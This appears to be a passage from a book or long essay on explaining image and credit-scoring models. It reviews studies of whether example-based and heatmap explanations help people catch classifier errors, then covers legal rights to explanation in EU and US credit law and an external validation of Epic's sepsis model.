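Training images may not include the cases that would best show where a classifier changes its output. Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2020) generate new images to supply such cases in *Black Box Explanation by Learning Image Exemplars in the Latent Feature Space*. Their program, ABELE, works with any image classifier it can run.

1. Compress the image into a few numbers, for instance four for a handwritten digit.
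2. Vary these numbers to create many similar images, and discard those that a second network judges unrealistic.
3. Turn the rest back into pictures and have the black box label them.
4. Fit a small decision tree that predicts the black box's labels from the compressed numbers.
5. Use the tree's rules to generate *exemplars*, which should get the same label as the original, and *counter-exemplars*, which should get a different one.

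For a handwritten 9, some of the exemplars closely resembled a 4 but still had a closed loop. A counter-exemplar with a gap at the top of the loop got the label "4". From these examples, a user can see roughly how far the digit could change before the label did.

ABELE produces its examples after the decision, so their faithfulness depends on how well the tree imitates the black box. Guidotti and colleagues compared the tree with the simple model that LIME fits. The tree imitated random forests better on all three datasets. LIME's model imitated neural networks slightly better, but less consistently from image to image. All the images were at most 32 by 32 pixels, and the researchers did not test the examples on people.

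The black box assigns the labels on these pictures, unlike those on training photographs. If the app generated a tern with a thinner bill and labelled it "elegant tern", the user would learn how the classifier responds to a thinner bill. The bird doesn't exist, so no ornithologist has identified it. A classifier that mistakes evening light for a Caspian tern's red bill would make the same mistake when labelling the generated pictures.

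### Five Caspian terns

Real photographs with correct labels can still be poor evidence if they all come from the predicted class. CUB-200 has about 30 training photographs of each species. Suppose the app outputs "Caspian tern" and then picks the five Caspian terns closest to the user's photograph. These birds will tend to be in a similar pose and similar light, perhaps with bills that look just as red. But if the app had output "elegant tern", it would have found five elegant terns that looked like the user's bird too.

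If such examples look convincing for 95% of correct labels and 90% of wrong ones, seeing a convincing set multiplies the odds that the label is right by only 1.06. The 20-neighbour voting method can hide this problem because its explanation shows only neighbours from the winning class, up to five of them. If 11 of the 20 were Caspian terns and nine were elegant terns, the user would see five Caspian terns. She would learn that the neighbours disagreed only if she noticed the 55% confidence score.

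Finding examples that look more like the input doesn't solve this. *Engram Memory Network* (2026) describes a classifier designed to retrieve training images that look like the input instead of typical members of a class. When the number of stored examples increased from 200 to 5,000, the retrieved images resembled the inputs more closely, but accuracy stayed between 96.63% and 96.69%.

### One neighbour from each likely species

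*PCNN* (Nguyen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the problem with a photograph wrongly labelled "Caspian tern". Its solution, probable-class nearest neighbours, shows the user the closest training photograph from each of the classifier's most likely labels. Here she would see one Caspian tern, one elegant tern and one royal tern, and could ask which her bird resembles most. She would also learn that elegant tern is a serious alternative, which she would need to know before asking for a contrastive explanation. Nguyen and colleagues also tested these examples on people, but the examples can be tested without human participants.

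That test uses a second network, the *comparator*, trained to take two photographs and output a number between 0 and 1 for how likely they are to show the same species. The method then revises the classifier's output.

1. Take the classifier's ten likeliest labels.
2. For each label, find the training photograph closest to the new one.
3. Have the comparator score the new photograph against each of these ten.
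4. Multiply each label's probability by its score, and output the label with the largest product.

Suppose the classifier gives Caspian tern 0.50, elegant tern 0.30 and royal tern 0.15, and the comparator scores their neighbours 0.3, 0.9 and 0.2. Multiplying each pair gives 0.15, 0.27 and 0.03, so the output changes from "Caspian tern" to "elegant tern".

The table gives the accuracy, in percent, of four bird classifiers on CUB-200. The most accurate one was first trained on iNaturalist, a large collection of wildlife photographs, and the others on general pictures.

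| Classifier | Alone | Comparator's scores only | Product of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (iNaturalist) | 85.83 | 87.72 | 88.59 |
| ResNet-50 | 62.98 | 71.63 | 74.46 |
| ResNet-34 | 62.81 | 71.92 | 74.59 |
| ResNet-18 | 60.22 | 66.78 | 71.09 |

The strongest classifier gained 2.76 points, which removed about a fifth of its errors. The largest gain among the weaker classifiers was 11.78 points. Gains were smaller for cars (1.33 to 3.03 points) and dogs (0.49 to 1.04 points). For dogs, the comparator's scores alone did worse than the original classifiers.

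The comparison with rival species therefore contains information about the right answer that the classifier had not used. But adding a second trained network could improve accuracy even without examples, since combining two models often helps, and the experiment doesn't fully separate the two effects. This matters most for the largest reported gain, 23.38 points, which came from pairing a weak classifier with a comparator trained for the strongest one. Much of that gain may come from the comparator's better features.

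Nguyen and colleagues also tried replacing the trained comparator with a simple measure of similarity between the strongest classifier's features. Accuracy fell to 60.20%, compared with 85.83% for the classifier alone. A vote among 20 neighbours using the same kind of features reached 85.46%, so the single closest photograph of each species seems to be a poor guide. The comparator worked best when it was trained on difficult pairs. Final accuracy was 88.59% when the training pairs used the classifier's likeliest wrong labels, and 86.55% when they used different-looking species chosen at random.

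A beginner who looks at one photograph of each tern is in a similar position to the untrained method. She has the right photographs, but she may compare the black caps and the sand instead of the bills.

The method also depends on the classifier to include the correct species among its candidates. The strongest classifier's top ten labels included the correct species for 98.63% of photographs. For the rest, and for any bird whose species the classifier has no label for, every neighbour belongs to the wrong species. The comparator's scores show why "elegant tern" moved ahead of "Caspian tern", but not why the classifier put "Caspian tern" first.

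## Experiments on whether explanations help people catch errors

A trained comparator can use one photograph of each likely species to correct some of a bird classifier's mistakes. To test whether people can also catch a model's mistakes, researchers show participants an input, the model's label and usually an explanation, and ask them to accept or reject the label.

A participant's overall accuracy can be misleading. Someone who accepts every label scores 90% if one label in ten is wrong, but only 50% if the researchers pick equal numbers of right and wrong labels. The share of right labels a participant accepts and the share of wrong labels they reject are more informative. An explanation that only makes people more trusting leads them to accept more labels of both kinds, and one that only makes them more suspicious has the opposite effect. A useful explanation would help people reject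 wrong labels without rejecting many right ones.

### Heatmaps against three similar photographs

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, recruited 320 people online. About half judged labels on ImageNet photographs, which mostly show familiar things, and the rest judged dog breeds. Everyone saw a photograph, the classifier's label and its confidence score. One group saw nothing else, while others also saw a heatmap or the three training photographs of the predicted class closest to the input. A third of the labels were right, a third were ordinary mistakes, and a third were for photographs to which the researchers had added faint noise to fool the classifier.

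The table gives the percentage of correct decisions.

| Shown with the confidence score | ImageNet | Dogs |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 72.44 | 61.71 |
| Grad-CAM heatmap | 72.58 | 60.56 |
| Extremal Perturbation heatmap | 73.85 | 56.67 |
| Heatmap of the most prominent object | 72.06 | 61.67 |
| Three nearest neighbours | 76.08 | 57.20 |

Extremal Perturbation looks for a small set of pixels that gives the label the highest score. The heatmap of the most prominent object came from a program that does not use the classifier, so it contains no information about the network. On ImageNet, the three kinds of heatmap still did not differ significantly in how much they helped people, even though Grad-CAM had passed the test of scrambling the network.

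On ImageNet, people who saw neighbours did significantly better than people who saw Grad-CAM. On dog images, people who saw neighbours did significantly worse than people who saw only the confidence score. No group did well on the dog images, where rejecting every label would have been right about two-thirds of the time.

The ranking also depends on the mix of images. When Nguyen and his co-authors left out the altered photographs and weighted the others by how often each type occurs in the full dataset, people shown neighbours did best on dogs, at 82.88%. A simple rule that accepts any label with a confidence of at least 0.5 scored 81.14%, and people shown heatmaps or only the confidence score did worse than the rule. On ImageNet, a similar rule scored 80.79%, people shown only the confidence score 84.79%, and people shown a heatmap up to 88.77%. Most people know what everyday objects look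 like, so they had something to compare the label with. Few know how similar dog breeds differ, so most were in the same position as the user with the tern.

Researchers often evaluate heatmaps by how much they overlap with a box a person drew around the object. These scores correlated only weakly with whether people made the right decision (between −0.12 and 0.22). Among 11 machine learning specialists who were also tested, the six who saw neighbours were right 76.67% of the time and the five who saw Grad-CAM were right 68.00% of the time, though groups this small can differ by chance.

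### Five birds of the predicted species

Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen (2022, often cited as Taesiri et al.) tested explanations of bird labels on 355 people, about 60 per type of explanation. Each person judged 30 labeled photographs from a pool in which half the labels were right. Everyone, including those who got no explanation, first saw six photographs of the predicted species.

The table gives percentages. Those marked "about" follow from the published accuracy and acceptance rates.

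| Explanation | Right labels accepted | Wrong labels rejected | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.87 | 41.22 | 65.50 |
| Five nearest neighbours | about 96 | 33.22 | 64.75 |
| Neighbours with matching patches marked (EMD-Corr) | 84.94 | about 50 | 67.64 |
| Neighbours with matching patches marked (CHM-Corr) | 85.99 | 53.45 | 69.72 |

People who saw five neighbours accepted nearly every right label, but they also accepted two-thirds of the wrong ones. (The PCNN paper gives 81.5% as their acceptance rate for wrong labels, but that was their rate for all labels.) Their overall accuracy was almost the same as without an explanation, so accuracy alone does not show the increase in over-reliance.

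On ImageNet, people without an explanation did best, at 81.56%, compared with 75.76% to 78.87% for the other groups. The groups saw different classifiers and photographs, so some of these differences may not be due to the explanations.

The researchers also calculated the accuracy of a team in which the classifier decides the cases it is confident about and people decide the rest. Averaged over four classifiers, the team was right on 86.80% of bird photographs and the classifiers alone on 86.78%. On ImageNet, the team's average gain was 2.11 points. The gain was about as large for the classifier without explanations (2.52) as for the best one with them (2.53), so it seems to come from dividing the work by confidence.

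*HIVE* tested whether explanations help people judge a model's predictions. It found that explanations led people to trust even incorrect predictions, and that people had trouble telling correct predictions from incorrect ones.

### How much of the gain is caution

PCNN shows one photograph from each of the classifier's most likely species. Nguyen, Chen and colleagues tested it on 60 volunteers from their institution. According to the paper's main text, 33 volunteers saw five photographs of the predicted species and 27 saw one photograph from each of the top five species. (An appendix lists 35 and 25, but the number of trials matches 33 and 27.) Each person judged 30 labels, about half of which were wrong.

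People who saw one species had an overall accuracy of 54.55%, compared with 64.58% for people who also saw its rivals. The first group rejected 22.28% of the wrong labels and the second 49.31%, but the second group also accepted fewer of the right labels, 79.78% compared with 90.99%. The paper reports that acceptance of all labels was 85.15% in the first group and 64.81% in the second.

Some of this improvement could be caution, because the group that saw the rival species also rejected more of the correct labels (20%). If the group that saw one species had rejected enough extra labels to match that rate, it would have caught about 32% of the errors by choosing the extra rejections at random, or about 40% by starting with the labels it doubted most. The second estimate uses signal detection theory, a standard model in psychology, and assumes that people's doubts about right and wrong labels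 follow two bell curves of equal width. The group that saw the rival species caught 49%. On these assumptions, caution explains between a third and two-thirds of the additional errors caught, and the rest suggests that people got better at telling the species apart.

The same calculation casts doubt on the benefit of marking patches in the 2022 study. One group saw the photographs CHM-Corr had chosen, but without the marks. Their overall accuracy and acceptance rate imply that they accepted about 93% of the right labels and rejected about 39% of the wrong ones. If they had simply become more suspicious and accepted 86% of the right labels, they would have rejected about 53% of the wrong ones, according to the calculation. The group with marked patches had these same rates. The researchers suggest that people may have trusted the classifier less when they saw marks on uninformative parts of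 the background.

Caution helped in both experiments because half of the labels were wrong. The classifier in the PCNN study is right on 88.59% of the test photographs. If labels were right at that rate and people accepted right labels and rejected wrong ones as often as they did in the experiment, 83.2% of their decisions would be right when shown one species and 76.3% when shown its rivals. Accepting every label would be right 88.6% of the time, more often than in either condition.

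With these acceptance rates, showing the rival species leads to more correct decisions only if over 29% of the labels are wrong. At the classifier's real error rate, showing them could still be worthwhile if missing an error is more than about three times as bad as rejecting a correct label. That might be true for a survey of breeding colonies, but probably not for a private notebook.

### Neighbours that change people's own answers

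Misleading examples might affect even people who can already identify the input. In *Won't you see my neighbor?*, Glasgow, Kopecky and colleagues (2022) tested 149 people on an easy task, deciding whether a photograph was about baseball. Participants gave their own answer, predicted the label a classifier would assign, and then learned which label it had assigned.

Each person judged three blocks of 20 photographs. In the last two blocks, people in half of the conditions also saw the four photographs closest to the input in a simplified map of the classifier's features. These neighbours did not have to come from the predicted class, and the researchers chose many inputs because they had neighbours from the other class.

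By the final block, people shown neighbours correctly predicted an average of 14.3 of the classifier's 20 outputs, compared with 12.8 for people not shown them. The difference is clear, but the classifier was right on 14 of the 20, so anyone who predicted the correct label every time would have scored 14. The neighbours helped when most of them belonged to the class the classifier output, and hurt when they did not.

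The neighbours also affected people's own answers. People who never saw neighbours identified about 98% of the photographs correctly. The other group did equally well in the first block, but its accuracy fell to 92.4% and 93.4% once the neighbours appeared. For one photograph, 99% of people without neighbours answered correctly, compared with only 56% of people with them. Glasgow and colleagues suggest that people had started to see the pictures as the classifier did. If so, an explanation can weaken the judgment a person needs to catch the classifier's errors.

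### Reasons in words

Bansal and colleagues ran a larger test with text and 1,626 participants. Some judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, and others answered logic questions from the American law school admission test. The researchers picked examples on which the AI was about as accurate as an average person. In one of the earlier studies they criticize, people were 51.1% accurate at detecting fake reviews on their own and 74.6% accurate with the AI's help, but the AI alone was 87.0% accurate.

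Everyone who had AI help saw the AI's answer and confidence score. Some also saw highlighted words from the review or a written argument for the answer, and some of the explanations came from human experts. In every condition, people with the AI outperformed both people alone and the AI alone. But people who saw explanations did not do significantly better than those who saw only the answer and confidence score. The explanations often made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and the two effects nearly cancelled out.

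In a pilot with beer reviews, highlighting the evidence for both answers reduced this effect. The main study therefore included explanations that covered only the AI's answer when the AI's confidence was high, and both answers when it was low. These explanations did not significantly improve accuracy either.

More recent experiments show a similar problem with explanations from language models. In *What large language models know and what people think they know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) found that people overestimated the accuracy of answers that came with a model's usual explanations. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. People judged accuracy more reliably when the researchers reworded the explanations to reflect the model's confidence.

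*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 308 people. Explanations made them rely more on both correct and incorrect answers. They relied less on incorrect answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation contained inconsistencies. Both give readers something to check, since a source can contradict the answer and an explanation that contradicts itself must be wrong somewhere. But a language model can also give a consistent explanation for a wrong answer.

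Expertise does not necessarily protect people from this effect. In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser and colleagues (2024) asked 85 healthcare practitioners to analyse chest X-rays with advice from an AI, explained by heatmaps, text or both. Written explanations alone led to significant over-reliance, and adding heatmaps reduced it. How useful an explanation was also depended on how much of it was factually correct and whether it tended to be correct when the advice was.

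This result seems to conflict with the experiments on ImageNet and dogs, where heatmaps performed poorly. The difference may be because a heatmap marks a place a doctor knows how to inspect, while a sentence about an X-ray can sound right no matter where the finding is supposed to be.

### Making a check cheaper than the task

People may accept wrong answers because checking takes too much effort, not because they can't do it. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, propose that people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit of being right. If reading an explanation takes as long as doing the task, they gain little from it. For example, an AI might estimate the calories in a photographed meal and explain its total by listing the calories in each ingredient. Checking that list would mean estimating nearly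 everything again.

In five experiments, 731 people used a simulated AI to find the exits of mazes. On easy mazes, they accepted wrong answers equally often with and without an explanation. On harder mazes, they accepted fewer wrong answers with an explanation, because checking the explanation was much less work than solving the maze.

The researchers then varied how easy the explanations were to follow, and easier ones reduced over-reliance more. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when correct ones earned them more money. In the last experiment, people put a higher monetary value on explanations that were easy to understand and on explanations of difficult mazes.

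These results fit Fok and Weld's theory that explanations help when people can check the answer, but they also suggest that the check must be worth the effort. For example, a beginner who only wants a name for her notebook may not bother to measure a tern's bill.

The mazes are a favourable case because nobody needs special knowledge to see that a path crosses a wall. Higher pay would encourage the user with the tern to look at its bill for longer, but she still wouldn't know which species it belonged to.

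Another way to make people check is to require some thought before they see the AI's explanation, for instance by making them wait. Vasconcelos and colleagues discuss an experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos in which such measures reduced over-reliance. The measures also made people reject correct answers more often, so overall performance did not improve significantly. Participants did best with the versions they liked and trusted least, so a developer who chose an explanation based on users' preferences might well pick the wrong one.

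### What users of a bird app said

Preferences can still show what people want to do with an explanation. For *Help Me Help the AI*, Kim, Watkins and colleagues (2023) interviewed 20 users of Merlin, an app that identifies birds from photographs and sound recordings. The users ranged from beginners to ornithologists. The researchers had no access to Merlin's models, so they showed each user mock-ups of four types of explanation.

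All 20 users found the examples of similar birds easy to understand, but eight found them uninformative. One said, "This kind of tells you nothing." The examples did not show which features Merlin had used, and the app already displays good photographs of each species. Four users thought examples would help them decide when to trust the app, because they could compare the birds themselves. Another user warned that beginners would still make mistakes when the species differ only in small details, and the bird experiments support this.

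Ten users complained that the heatmaps were too coarse or uninformative, often because they highlighted the whole bird. One user found a heatmap helpful when the app confused a marsh wren with a house wren. The heatmap left out the white eyebrow that distinguishes the marsh wren, and the user already knew that the eyebrow mattered.

A third type of explanation listed features such as "long beak" with a number for each. One user said she could reject an identification if the list included red feathers and the bird had none. Others found the numbers confusing and the features too general, and wanted the specific terms birders use.

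Fourteen users preferred prototypes, which match parts of the photograph to parts of other birds, similar to the way birders teach one another. This preference doesn't show that prototypes would help anyone catch errors. The users also saw mock-ups, and a real network might match parts that look different to a person.

Many users wanted explanations for other reasons. Some hoped to learn to identify birds without the app, or to take photographs that it would recognise more easily. A convincing explanation of a wrong label could do lasting harm, because a beginner might learn the wrong features and use them again. Two users raised this concern. Experiments that only count accepted and rejected labels don't measure this risk or the benefit of learning.

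### Rejecting a model instead of a label

Explanations may be more useful for deciding whether to use a model at all. Ribeiro and colleagues tested this in their paper on LIME, using a classifier they deliberately trained badly to tell wolves from huskies. They chose 20 training photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, so the classifier learned to detect snow.

"Why Should I Trust You?", the paper that introduced LIME, reports an experiment with a classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies by looking for snow in the photograph. Ten of its predictions were shown to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. Eight of the predictions were correct. In the other two, the classifier had labelled a husky in snow as a wolf and a wolf without snow as a husky. Before seeing any explanations, 10 of the students trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned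 snow as something it might be using. The students then saw LIME's explanations for the same photographs, which highlighted the snow. Afterwards, 3 trusted the classifier and 25 mentioned snow.

The students could spot the fault without knowing how to tell a husky from a wolf, because they only had to recognise that snow isn't part of either animal. That is much easier than judging the thickness of a tern's bill. A person who sees the same fault in several explanations can also reject the model without working out which of its labels are wrong.

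But every student saw the bad classifier, so the experiment can't show whether explanations would also have made them distrust a good one. The increase from 12 to 25 students who mentioned snow is better evidence than the fall in trust, because general suspicion would not have led them to name the right cause. Even so, part of the increase may have come from seeing the same photographs twice. The increase also required a heatmap that marked the snow because the classifier used it. In the X-ray experiments by Adebayo and colleagues, heatmaps marked a hospital tag even when the network did not rely on it, which could have led people to reject a sound network.

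### Test conditions and ordinary use

In most of these experiments, participants saw far more errors than an ordinary user would. One can recalculate their scores for a lower error rate, as with PCNN, but this assumes they would still make the same decisions. People who rarely see a mistake may stop checking, so they could miss more errors than the recalculation suggests, and they might also reject fewer correct labels.

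Most participants were not specialists, and they had little to lose. The maze experiments suggest that people check more carefully when a correct answer is worth more to them. A doctor has stronger reasons to be careful than someone paid by the hour for an online study, but may have less time. The practitioners in Kayser and colleagues' study had relevant expertise, but their decisions did not affect real patients.

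The samples also overrepresent attentive people. Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen admitted only people who got every practice question right, and in their ImageNet test they removed participants who scored close to chance. The PCNN volunteers weren't screened this way, but they were told not to use the internet or ask anyone for help. The user on the beach could open a field guide, photograph the tern from the side or ask another birdwatcher. An explanation that doesn't let her identify the bird might still prompt her to do one of these things, which participants can't do because they have to answer yes or no from a single picture.

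Rejecting a wrong label was also enough to count as a correct decision. In ordinary use, someone who rejects "Caspian tern" still has to find out what the bird is. We can't tell from these results how many of the people who caught an error could have named the right species.

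## What courts, lenders and hospitals accept as reasons

Unlike the participants in those experiments, someone who has been refused credit can only ask for reasons and dispute them, because the lender has already acted on the model's output. Credit laws specify which reasons the lender must give her, so they show what legislators and judges think an explanation must provide.

### A refused phone contract

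The leading European case, the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), began when an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer, known as CK, a contract worth €10 a month. Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a company that rates people's credit, had assessed her finances automatically and found them too weak. CK complained to the data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to tell her how the assessment worked. The company went to court, arguing that anything beyond what it had already told her was a trade secret.

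The company had given CK a score and said that certain socio-demographic data had been "given equal weighting". In October 2019, a federal court ruled that this explanation was not enough. The city of Vienna then declined to enforce the ruling, saying that the company had met its obligation, although the company had told CK nothing new.

CK took the city to an administrative court, which noticed that the information she had received showed very good credit, although the company's actual profiling had classed her as unable to afford €10 a month. She had reason to doubt the explanation because it did not fit the refusal. She would have had no such reason if the company had sent her an equally untrue explanation that did fit.

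The administrative court appointed an expert, who said CK should receive her own data, the formula, the value she got for each factor, and the ranges of data that receive the same value. He also wanted her to have a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after her own, so that she could check the company's account. If someone with the same data had received a different score, for example, the stated formula could not be the one the company used.

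### What the customer must be told

The Court of Justice answered the administrative court's questions in February 2025. It held that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles a person subject to an automated decision to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. She must be able to understand which of her data the company used and how. A complex formula or a description of every step isn't enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The company must explain the decision even if the calculation is complex.

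The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result, which is known as a counterfactual explanation.

The words "actually applied" require the explanation to be faithful. A sensible argument for refusing CK would not meet this requirement if the company had refused her on other grounds. But the Court does not require the company to show that its score is correct. Suppose CK learned that she would have got the contract if she had been ten years older. That could be a true account of the model even if age had no bearing on her ability to pay €10 a month.

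The Court wants the explanation for a different reason. The GDPR lets people state their view of an automated decision and contest it, which they can't do properly without understanding why it went against them. CK can use the explanation to argue against the decision, and whoever reviews her complaint then has to judge whether her argument is good.

CK can check some of what the company tells her, because she has a separate right to see her data and make sure they are correct. If the actual profiling result differs from the one she was shown, the company must also explain how it reached the actual result. If it claims a trade secret, it must give the material to the authority or a court, which decides how much she may see. An Austrian rule that generally denied access in such cases is incompatible with the GDPR. In practice, a judge may be the only outsider able to compare the explanation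 with the model.

The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), notes that the national court still has to decide the dispute itself. When the release came out, more than five years had passed since the federal court ruled in CK's favour.

### A right that applies but has little to act on

The GDPR right covers decisions based solely on automated processing. Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act adds a right that also covers decisions a person makes with a model's help. It applies when a decision is based on the output of a high-risk system listed in the Act's Annex III and has legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can ask the organisation using the system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. Explaining the system's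 role would mean describing the process, while the "main elements" could include reasons that the people involved relied on.

Amendments that entered into force on 27 July 2026 changed much of the Act's timetable. According to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), provisions that were not already in force and were not postponed apply from 2 August 2026. The amending regulation, published on EUR-Lex, postpones only the first three sections of Chapter III. Article 86 is in a different chapter, so it has applied since that date.

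The right to an explanation under Article 86 probably applies to few systems yet, because the rules that classify systems as high-risk are in the postponed sections. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for Annex III systems, and the law firm COBALT lists creditworthiness assessment among the uses affected. Annex III already lists these systems, so the right arguably already binds anyone who uses one. But the amended Article 111 exempts high-risk systems that were on the market before the postponed date, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. For systems intended for public authorities, the exemption ends on 2 August 2030. A private company that keeps an older system unchanged might never have to give explanations under Article 86.

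Górski (2026) argues in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* that Article 86 does not cover credit scoring, because it applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. Borrowers may therefore have to rely on the Consumer Credit Directive, which already provides that right for loans. When a lender assesses a consumer by automated processing, the directive entitles her to a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the processing and its effect on the decision.

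### Specific reasons in American credit law

The United States has required lenders to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s, under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires the reasons to be specific and to include the principal ones. A lender can't merely say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score or did not meet its internal standards. A label such as "refused" is therefore not enough, even with a number attached.

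The official commentary on Regulation B requires a lender's reasons to relate to factors it actually considered or scored. The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of employment" is enough. It must also name a principal reason even if the applicant may not see how that reason relates to creditworthiness. So American law, too, puts the faithfulness of reasons before their quality, though it requires less detail than the Court of Justice.

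A lender that uses a scoring system still has to decide which factors were the principal ones. The commentary allows several methods. One compares the applicant's points for each factor with the average among applicants who only just passed, and another uses the average among all applicants. In both, the lender gives the factors with the largest shortfalls as its reasons.

The two methods can give different results. Suppose an applicant gets 20 points for income, 5 for time in her job and 10 for her debts.

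| | Income | Time in job | Debts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant's points | 20 | 5 | 10 |
| Average of those who just passed | 26 | 17 | 12 |
| Shortfall | 6 | 12 | 2 |
| Average of all applicants | 38 | 19 | 14 |
| Shortfall | 18 | 14 | 4 |

The first method gives time in her job as the main reason, and the second gives income. Both describe the same score accurately. They differ because the first explains why she did worse than people who barely passed, and the second explains why she did worse than applicants in general.

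Points per factor are easy to read off a simple scorecard but not off a large neural network. In a May 2022 circular, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, said that a lender may not use a complex algorithm if doing so means it can't give specific and accurate reasons. In a second circular, in September 2023, the bureau warned lenders not to pick the nearest item from its sample checklist if that item does not reflect the real reason. Both circulars interpret a duty that comes from the Act and Regulation B, so the duty would remain if either circular were withdrawn.

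A lender that uses LIME or SHAP to find its reasons takes on those methods' problems. If the two methods give different factors for the same refusal, the lender has to find out which factors the model relied on, and the applicant has no way to check.

### Does a lender owe an argument?

Górski thinks an accurate technical explanation still tells a borrower too little. If a tool reported that being 55 contributed 40% towards her rejection, she would know what the model did, but not whether the lender was entitled to count her age against her. He warns of a "regulatory fiction", in which lenders formally comply with the duty to be transparent but borrowers learn nothing they can use.

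Górski draws on a distinction from the philosophy of science. The context of discovery is how someone arrived at a conclusion, and the context of justification is the reasons that support it. A chemist may think of a formula in a dream, but she has to defend it with experiments. Górski places technical explanation in the first context and legal reasoning in the second. He would read the right to explanation broadly, so that a lender owes both a technical explanation and a legal justification.

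The Consumer Credit Directive requires lenders to assess borrowers on relevant and accurate information about their income, expenses and other financial circumstances, limited to what is necessary and proportionate to the loan. A lender could therefore have to justify each factor it used as relevant, accurate and necessary. If its model used the applicant's contacts on a social network, the lender would have to explain why those count as financial circumstances.

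This resembles the case Babic and colleagues make for the patient in the kidney queue, but Górski keeps the technical explanation as well. He is right to keep it, because a lender that had to give only a justification could defend a refusal with a respectable argument about income when the refusal depended on something else. The technical explanation limits the lender to defending the decision it made. Even if a borrower receives both, the lender's argument can be lawful and accurate about how the decision was made but still wrong about her, since she might have repaid the loan.

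### Contesting one decision and defending a model

Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, separate contesting a decision from defending the use of a model, two tasks that Górski's proposal combines. A person who contests a decision has to find the error in her own case, and she needs enough information to demand that someone revoke the decision. A model's developers and the authorities that use it have to defend its use for everyone it may be applied to. Huang and Grote call this second task "justification", a broader use of the word than the one here because it covers the whole model rather than one output.

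The evidence for the two tasks also differs. Developers defend a model with its track record, which applicants can't be expected to evaluate. Huang and Grote propose a division of labour in which experts validate, audit and monitor the model, and the public is assured that this work meets a proper standard. Schmidt and Blatt's certifiers would do much the same job.

A model can have a fault that is impossible to detect from any individual decision. Huang and Grote mention a health system that used the cost of patients' care as a stand-in for their medical needs, though cost may not reflect need adequately. A patient could receive a true explanation of her score, based on correct data, and still find no error to challenge, because the mistake was the developers' choice of what to predict.

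A lender with a well-validated model can still refuse someone because a clerk typed her income as $3,000 instead of $30,000. The lender can't answer her complaint by citing the model's track record.

Huang and Grote doubt that counterfactual explanations are a good way to find errors like this one. The lender might tell the applicant that she would have been approved if she had closed one credit card. That is true of the model, given the income on file, but it doesn't reveal that the income was mistyped. If the explanation had named income, she would have spotted the mistake at once. The Court of Justice is more optimistic about counterfactuals than Huang and Grote are. The applicant's separate right to see her data would help with this particular error.

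Their remedy is to let applicants try a limited number of changes and see what the model returns for each. CK, for instance, could have tested whether her address mattered by entering one across the street. If that reversed the refusal, she would have had a concrete objection. But she would have had to suspect the right factor, just as the developer in the tern example has to suspect the sand.

### The case against explanations as legal reasons

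*The Case Against Explainability* (Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach, 2023) questions whether explanations of a model can serve the same functions as reasons in law. It finds that giving reasons in law has four functions: it leads to better and more just decisions, supports due process, respects the people involved as autonomous agents, and strengthens the decision maker's authority.

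Most of these functions depend on how giving reasons affects a human decision maker. A judge who knows she must write an opinion will work more slowly and carefully, and may abandon a ruling she finds she can't defend. A classifier that outputs "refuse" would produce the same output whether or not another program later described it. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues conclude that explanations for end users fail at the first three functions or are unsuited to them.

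They worry because they think explanations are very good at the fourth. People accept a decision more readily when it comes with reasons, and a company could exploit this with persuasive but unreliable explanations. The experiments in which explanations made people accept more wrong answers give this concern some support. A right to explanation could then leave people worse off than a refusal without reasons, because an unreliable explanation could persuade them that the decision was fair.

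One can reply that humans still make decisions, but at an earlier stage, when people at the lender choose the model, the factors and the cut-off score. If they know they will have to name the reasons for each refusal, they may leave out a factor they would be embarrassed to disclose, or choose a model they can interpret. The bureau's 2022 circular relies on this effect, since it rules out models for which a lender can't give reasons.

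The reply works less well for due process. Reasons help people contest decisions, and CK could not have exposed the conflict between her score and the refusal without the information she had. But she also needed an authority, an expert and several courts, and an explanation is much less useful to someone who has nobody to take it to.

These rulings and statutes don't show how often the legally required reasons lead anyone to discover a mistaken refusal. To measure that, someone would have to know which rejected applicants would have repaid, and a lender rarely finds out. CK's case was also unusual because the explanation visibly contradicted the decision, so we can't infer from it how other applicants fare.

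### A sepsis alarm checked against patients

Hospitals can count errors more easily, because they can see whether a patient develops the predicted illness, but they don't always do so before they start using a model. Epic, which supplies hospitals with electronic health records, built a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of American hospitals had adopted it by 2021, although there was little independent evidence of its accuracy.

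In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's hospital system. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of these stays, or about 7%. The model's AUC was 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. Guessing would give 0.5 on this measure, which Wu and Zhang also used for their face network.

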